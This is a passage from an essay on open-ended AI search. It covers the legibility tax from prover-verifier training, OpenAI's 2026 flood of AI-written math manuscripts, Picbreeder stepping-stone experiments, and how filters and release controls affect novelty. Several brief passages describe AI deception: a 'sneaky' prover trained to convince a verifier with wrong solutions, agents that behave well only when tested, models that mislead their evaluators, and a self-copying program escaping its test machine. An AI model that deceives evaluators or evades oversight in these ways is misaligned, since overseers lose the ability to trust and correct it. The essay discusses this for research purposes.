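2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that do so.

The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so the same tricks are less likely to work again. By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. OpenAI reports that this training improved accuracy half as much as rewarding correctness alone. For example, if the original model solved 50% of problems and the one trained only for correctness solved 90%, the checkable model would solve 70%. Kirchner and colleagues call this 20-point gap between the two trained models the legibility tax.

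That estimate may be too high or too low. The researchers used different stopping rules for different kinds of training, so they didn't compare the methods using equal amounts of computing. They also admit that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but still readable. The problems were easy and had known answers. A judge given five minutes might also have followed solutions that seemed incomprehensible in 45 seconds.

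The choice of verifier also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to check. The researchers hadn't tuned every setting, so this isn't a firm rule, but it suggests that an answer that satisfies a very capable AI reader won't necessarily be readable to people.

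*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a smaller loss in performance for a more modest kind of readability. During training, the language model's reasoning tended to mix languages, so its developers added a reward for keeping to one. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent, while performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. But reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow, so this result is weak evidence of how much performance would fall if the reasoning had to be understandable.

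Readable forms can also help a search. ExpEvolve extracted high-level ideas from its programs, and those ideas helped its search. If people could learn from them too, the legibility cost might be negative, since the readable search would find better programs on the same budget. The experiment did not test whether people could learn from the ideas.

### Proofs that outrun their readers

Checking an answer and learning from it can take very different amounts of work. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A successful check makes it practically certain that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, and they may not understand why the statement is true.

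This kind of checking can add a modest amount of time. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026) reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, so checking added about a fifth to the time. These figures don't include the time mathematicians would need to learn from the proof.

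On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Although the model was answering questions it was given, not doing open-ended search, the release shows how quickly a system can produce more than people can read. If an expert needed 40 hours for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

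Many of the proofs come with Lean versions. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* (2026) reports 300 formalized results. People have to check the rest, and errors appeared quickly. Mint, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

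According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the new result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal. Other mathematicians struggled to learn anything from the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

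That is one reader's opinion of one paper, but Tom's Hardware describes similar complaints. Researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and some results that other people had already proved. Critics also worry that mathematicians can't build on a solution if they don't know how the model reached it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that the release had wiped out the research programs of some early-career mathematicians. He accuses OpenAI of using his ideas in its Navier–Stokes work, which OpenAI denies. But if he is right about the younger researchers, the release may also reduce the number of people who could eventually explain the results.

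A machine check can't measure this loss. To find out whether a proof has taught its readers anything, someone would have to give them a related problem and see whether they do better than mathematicians who haven't read it. Brinkmann and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy. Biologists can use its predictions, but it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

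### Slower release, translation and rewards for teaching

A laboratory can choose to release results no faster than people can read them. If OpenAI had released ten manuscripts a week instead of 722 in a day, it might have found the sign error before publication. Slowing down delays results without requiring the model to find worse ones, but it doesn't make an unintelligible proof clearer. If the search keeps running while the results wait, it will also build new artifacts on a growing number of unread ones. To prevent this, the studio would have to slow the search itself, or at least quarantine unread levels.

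Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model find the best answer it can and training a second to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea with a translator that must turn a fixed solver's solution into a form a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. The solver can then train for correctness alone, so making the solution readable needn't reduce its accuracy. The translator still uses computing, which belongs in the budget when the studio compares this method with a restricted search.

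A translator may also write a convincing but wrong explanation. EvoMaestro's generated descriptions of programs carry the same risk. Or the translator may find a correct explanation that has little to do with how the solver got its answer. That could be fine for teaching a theorem, but it would mislead someone who wants to predict what the solver will do next.

OpenAI used a limited form of translation in its October release. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), people edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, and the company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It also plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. These may help, but they depend on the same scarce experts.

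**Rewards for teaching.** The studio could instead reward the search for what people learn:

teaching gain = score on new problems after the lesson − score before it.

Across the four grandmasters, the gain was about 21 percentage points. Calculating this reward with human learners for every candidate would be far too slow, so a search would need simulated learners, as in Schut and colleagues' second test. Schut and colleagues warn that people may not be able to learn an idea that one AI system can teach another. A search could also earn a high reward by teaching something trivial. For example, a level with one obvious trick might raise designers' scores from 0% to 100% but be useless to the studio.

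Requiring a minimum teaching gain would avoid that problem, because the search would still rank the levels that meet it by quality. This is the restricted search from the start of the section, so any loss of quality from the restriction would remain.

The reward must also depend on whether the reader has learned something true. In a variation on their experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, even if the solution was wrong. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, but a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

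Translation is probably the best remedy to try first, because it doesn't restrict what the search can find. The studio could give each translated level to a few designers, then test those designers on a new level. It could release the levels they learn from and quarantine the others until someone writes a better explanation. If the number of quarantined levels keeps growing, the studio can slow the search or add the pass mark, and compare what is lost with each.

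## Testing whether steering ends open-endedness

If the studio rejects levels that designers can't learn from, it may lose only a few routes, but the rejections could also eventually stop the search from producing anything new.

The argument for this pessimistic view relies on the idea of stepping stones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes the path to an innovative solution as a series of waypoints that nobody knows in advance and that may not increasingly resemble the solution. Someone who has to approve every artifact therefore can't tell which dull ones to keep. Sheth and colleagues cite Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, for the view that following a specified objective won't solve some problems.

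POET itself is an example, because it occasionally moves a simulated walker to a different obstacle course. Hughes and colleagues note that its walkers eventually solve courses that direct optimization can't solve. What a walker learned on one course helped it on another, although nobody had planned the sequence of courses.

### Six pictures as fixed targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a search aims directly at a valuable result. They took six grayscale pictures that Picbreeder's users had bred, including the famous skull, and tried to evolve them again with the same algorithm and the same kind of network. This time a program chose the parents, favoring pictures that resembled the target, and each generation had 150 pictures instead of 15.

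The program compared the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighboring pixels. If a feature has the value c in the new picture and t in the target, then

difference d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

score = 1 − (average d)².

Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, and a run succeeded if a picture scored more than 0.75. The paper equates this threshold with an average error of 5.75%, which fits the formula only if the square is left out. With the square, a picture whose features were all off by almost 14% would still pass.

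| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

At 15 pictures per generation, the users who bred the skull chose from about 1,110 pictures in total. The 20 automated runs went through about 90 million without finding it.

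The skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull has no basis for keeping a donut, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate comparison would only give such ancestors lower scores. Even the runs that succeeded in reproducing the crescent produced less compact networks, with 26 connections on average compared with 7 in the original.

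But the experiment compares two different tasks. Picbreeder's users never set out to find this skull, and the researchers picked it afterwards from thousands of pictures. If Picbreeder started again from nothing, its users would probably never breed the same skull. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person who tries to breed it from scratch will almost certainly fail. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is that it keeps producing interesting pictures of some kind. That is a good reason not to judge an open-ended search by whether it hits a particular target, but it doesn't show that a search without a target would have reached these six pictures more often.

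### Keeping what doesn't resemble the target

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the same challenge with a quality-diversity search. This search also had a picture to match, but a donut could survive in its own cell of the archive without competing with pictures that looked more like skulls. The paper reports that the quality-diversity search far outperformed the objective-based one at matching pictures that users had evolved.

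Gradient descent can also reproduce the skull. Kumar and colleagues showed this by training a network whose layout they had fixed in advance. So a search can reach a picture even when that picture is its fixed target. Woolley and Stanley's search failed because it scored every intermediate picture by its resemblance to the target and had no protected place for pictures that didn't resemble it.

Keeping variety also helps in domains other than pictures. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists experiments with virtual creatures, neural networks and soft robots in which quality-diversity search found a better single solution than searches that looked only for the best one. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compares three algorithms that evolve modular robots, and the quality-diversity algorithm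 produced the best-performing robot. When the researchers traced the robots' ancestry, they found that this algorithm's stepping stones were also more varied and performed better than those of the other two. Stepping stones can therefore be good artifacts themselves, although the comparison doesn't show how many of them a strict judge would have rejected.

### From fixed targets to loose filters

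A value filter rejects some artifacts and leaves the rest available to the search, without ranking them by their distance from a goal. A filter against offensive pictures would have allowed the crescent, the donut and the dish.

A user selected each of the skull's ancestors because it was appealing in its own right, but nobody would have approved the donut *as a step toward a skull*. Woolley and Stanley's results are therefore strong evidence against filtering levels by whether they bring the studio closer to its goal. They provide very little evidence about filtering levels by whether they humiliate players.

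Some filtering may even help. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that when there are many possible behaviors, novelty search can use most of its resources exploring regions that lead nowhere promising. In Chromaria, a loose minimal criterion led to more interesting behavior than having no criterion.

Still, a filter inside the search applies to every ancestor, so even a lenient one can add up to a severe one. Suppose a valuable level would have 30 ancestors and each passes the filter with a probability of 0.9. The chance that the whole lineage survives is

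0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042.

That is about 4%. But there may be other ways to reach an equally good level. If 50 independent lineages could each lead to one, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.042)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If all of them need the same ancestor and the filter excludes it, none survives, and having 5,000 lineages instead of 50 wouldn't help.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the 50 lineages share their first 20 ancestors and then separate for the last ten. The shared ancestors all pass the filter only 12% of the time. If they do, at least one of the 50 branches will almost certainly pass the remaining steps. The amount of ancestry the lineages share can therefore matter as much as the strictness of the filter.

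The calculation also assumes that each ancestor passes or fails the filter independently. But related levels tend to share traits, so a filter against violence may pass every level in one family and reject every level in another. If it passes nine families in ten, 90% of lineages survive, however long they are.

How often the filter acts also matters. An average Picbreeder picture had about 151 generations behind it, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. A filter with the same 0.9 pass rate would keep about 35% of lineages if it checked only ten published ancestors, but only about one in eight million if it checked one ancestor in every generation. A studio worried about losing stepping stones could therefore let designers experiment freely within a session and filter only what they add to the shared archive.

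The studio would still have to measure how many lineages lead to its best levels and how many ancestors they share.

### Losing the people who are supposed to benefit

Another reply, which doesn't depend on counting lineages, draws on Hughes and colleagues' claim that a system isn't open-ended for people who can't learn from it. If they are right, leaving such a search unsteered doesn't preserve its open-endedness for those people. They regard the ability to help human observers follow what it does as one of the minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building.

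This is a good answer to the claim that an unsteered search is open-ended by default. But it only settles what to call the search, and steering still loses stepping stones. A level that nobody can follow might have a descendant that a ten-year-old could learn from, and a filter for learnability would remove both. The argument also applies only to steering toward things people can learn, not to filters for taste, profit or harm.

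Hughes and colleagues think a complete solution must also bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. A filter that silently discards whatever its judge finds strange can't meet this requirement. The studio could have the filter send strange levels to a designer and reject only those it recognizes as harmful.

### Shaping the products afterwards

People may not need to steer an open-ended search at all if they can reshape what it produces. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of dogs. Natural evolution, an open-ended process, produced wolves without human direction, and people later bred them for docility. Fox breeders got a similar result much faster, again by selectively breeding an animal that evolution had already produced.

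If this works for AI, a laboratory could let the search run, pick a promising agent and breed a safer version of it. The lost-ancestor problem would largely disappear, because the laboratory would start shaping the agent only after the search had found it.

But the fox breeders could check each generation for a visible trait, and the animals couldn't do much damage in the meantime. When people changed something and let a whole ecology determine the consequences, the results were often bad. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and Australia's cane toads are a similar case. The damage depended on how the animals interacted with everything around them, which people couldn't have learned by inspecting a single animal.

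An evolved agent could resemble either case. Breeding may remove a fault that is visible in a short test, but breeding the tamest individual may not remove one that appears only when thousands of agents trade with one another. If an agent can recognize a test, selecting for good behavior under testing could favor agents that behave well only when tested. Sheth and colleagues cite work in which language models learned to mislead the people evaluating them. Breeding also starts too late if the original agent was dangerous from the moment it ran.

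### Searching widely and releasing little

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The first society may spread better ways to make weapons, and the second may make little progress.

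Each society either frees both exploring and sharing or restricts both. A laboratory can instead let the search explore almost anything in isolation, keep the strange and ugly ancestors, and release only the artifacts that people have understood and endorsed. A kind level can then descend from a cruel one that no player sees. Sheth and colleagues likewise suggest sandboxes and limits on real-world actions while oversight methods mature.

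For game levels, a release filter answers most of the stepping-stone argument, because the search can still build on the levels the filter removes. However, the search uses some of its compute on levels the studio will never publish, and the judges see finished levels whose ancestry they may not have followed.

However, isolation protects people only if the harm comes from release. Instructions for a new toxin are dangerous as soon as they exist, because someone could steal or leak them. A self-copying program might escape from the computer it is tested on. A robot can injure someone during a trial, before anyone decides whether to sell it. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are more dangerous when they act immediately in an environment, as an agent does when its evaluation requires internet access.

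The check therefore has to come before the harm could occur: before publication for a cruel game level, before the physical trial for a robot controller, and before the search generates any candidates for a dangerous class of molecules. In the last case, a laboratory has to exclude whole regions from the search and accept that it will never learn what they might have led to. This is a real loss, as the stepping-stone argument implies, but the argument gives no reason to think the loss outweighs the danger.

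### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two worsens the third. They define speed as the rate at which a search generates artifacts, novelty as how original those artifacts are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They say the trade-off is structural and follows from the core properties of open-ended exploration, in which case it would apply wherever the filter sits.

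Their mathematical definition of open-endedness doesn't include speed, though, and they don't derive the triangle from novelty and learnability. Instead they give an example. The AI agent OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its community registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

This is a plausible case of growth outpacing security. But the example has no slower registry for comparison, and the number of users isn't speed as Sheth and colleagues define it. The example also includes no measure of how novel the skills were, and a careless team could have produced just as many vulnerabilities in 5,400 copies of familiar software.

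The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to cases where review time is fixed and fully used, so that more novelty means less speed or less safety. Suppose the studio has 100 hours a week for reviewing levels. If an ordinary level takes two hours, the studio can review 50 a week. If a more novel level takes four, the studio can review 25, or release 50 with half the checking they need.

But the amount of review needed can change. If a better explanation tool cut the review time for a novel level to one hour, the studio could fully review 100 of them a week, which would increase speed and novelty without reducing safety. Cutting waste can also make a search faster without sacrificing novelty or safety. For example, a coding system could stop adding back lines it had already deleted.

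Sheth and colleagues discuss a case in which novelty helps safety. Researchers use open-ended search to invent varied attacks on AI models so that developers can find weaknesses before someone else does. Sheth and colleagues reply that these benefits don't remove the need for safety analysis, which is true but doesn't show that the triangle holds. In their figure caption, they make the weaker claim that nobody can maximize all three at once. That is probably right, as it is for most goals that compete for the same resources, but it doesn't imply that every safety measure reduces novelty.

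### Forking the search

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that could replace some of this argument with data. Researchers would run a search for a set time, copy its complete state, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how much the outcomes depend on chance. The idea comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked what would happen if the history of life were replayed. He doubted that human-level intelligence would evolve again.

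The studio could use the same method to test a filter:

1. Run the level generator without the filter, then save everything, including the archive.
2. Make 30 copies. Ten continue without the filter and ten use it. The last ten use a dummy filter that rejects the same share of levels at random.
3. Give each copy the same amount of computing and a different random seed. In the unfiltered copies, run the filter anyway and record its verdicts without acting on them.
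4. Mix the final levels from all the copies, hide where they came from, and ask people which ones they value.

The dummy filter shows whether any loss comes from rejecting these particular levels or from rejecting so many. The ten unfiltered copies show how much results vary by chance. If one of them finds 20 valued levels and another finds 50, a filtered run that finds 30 doesn't show that the filter had any effect.

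The studio would compare coverage using a behavior descriptor that the search didn't use. It would measure continued novelty by counting the new kinds of level that appear late in the run, since a filtered search could have a large archive and still have stopped discovering anything. Finally, it would count the valued levels that descend from a level the filter rejected. With invented figures, the averages might look like this:

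| Average per run | No filter during search | Filter, if the search finds detours | Filter, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, of 100 | 80 | 76 | 41 |
| New kinds of level in the last quarter | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Valued levels that pass the filter | 32 | 30 | 9 |
| Of these, with a rejected ancestor | 24 | 0 | 0 |

In the unfiltered runs, 75% of the valued levels have an ancestor that the filter would reject. But if the search can find other paths with the filter on, only two of the 32 levels are lost. The ancestry count covers only the paths the search happened to take, so filtered runs are needed to show whether it could have taken others.

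A high share may also mean little when lineages are long. If the filter independently rejects 10% of all levels and each level has 30 ancestors, about 96% of levels, valued or not, will have at least one rejected ancestor. The studio should therefore check whether the share is higher among valued levels than among the rest.

The row of valued levels also compares filtering at release with filtering during the search. Passing the final levels of an unfiltered run through the filter gives the same result as filtering at release. If this yields 32 good levels and the filtered search yields 30, the studio loses little by filtering early. The filtered search could even yield more good levels, because it doesn't use compute on the descendants of rejected levels.

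The timing of the fork can change the result, so the studio should try forking both on the first day and after six months. A filter that starts on the first day may block the ancestors of everything that follows, while one that starts after six months starts with an archive full of stepping stones from the unfiltered period. The studio should also remove rejected levels from the saved archive in the filtered copies, and count only rejected ancestors that appeared after the fork.

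Researchers can't run this test on dangerous artifacts, because the unfiltered copies of the search would produce them. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend studying control in low-stakes systems that still represent the risky ones. Researchers could forbid a harmless category, such as pictures of mushrooms, and see what else disappears from the output. The result might not carry over to molecules or self-modifying agents. A month of continued novelty is also weak evidence that the search will keep producing novelty over the following year.

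### Experiments that supply parts of the test

The Chromaria experiment came close in one respect to testing whether steering ends open-endedness, because its runs shared a starting point and differed only in strictness. However, nobody asked people which creatures they valued.

Earle and colleagues also reduced the steering in some runs by replacing their model's selections with random ones. Making a quarter of the selections random increased variety a little, but making all of them random within sessions brought visual coverage back to 0.610, about the same as with no random selections.

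This evidence concerns choosing favorites, not rejecting a forbidden class. The researchers started each run afresh instead of forking a shared one, and they didn't count rejected ancestors. Each run ended after 2,000 sessions, so the results can't show whether steering would exhaust the search later.

In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) study which intermediate solutions contribute to better ones. They use search trajectory networks, which map how an optimization algorithm behaves. A studio could mark the levels its filter rejects on such a map and see whether they lie on many paths or few.

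Researchers could start with an easier test that uses the surviving record of Picbreeder's pictures and their ancestry. They could run a proposed filter over the whole collection and count how many of the best-liked pictures descend from a picture it rejects. The count would be a rough upper limit on the damage, because users might have reached some of those pictures through other ancestors that the filter accepts.
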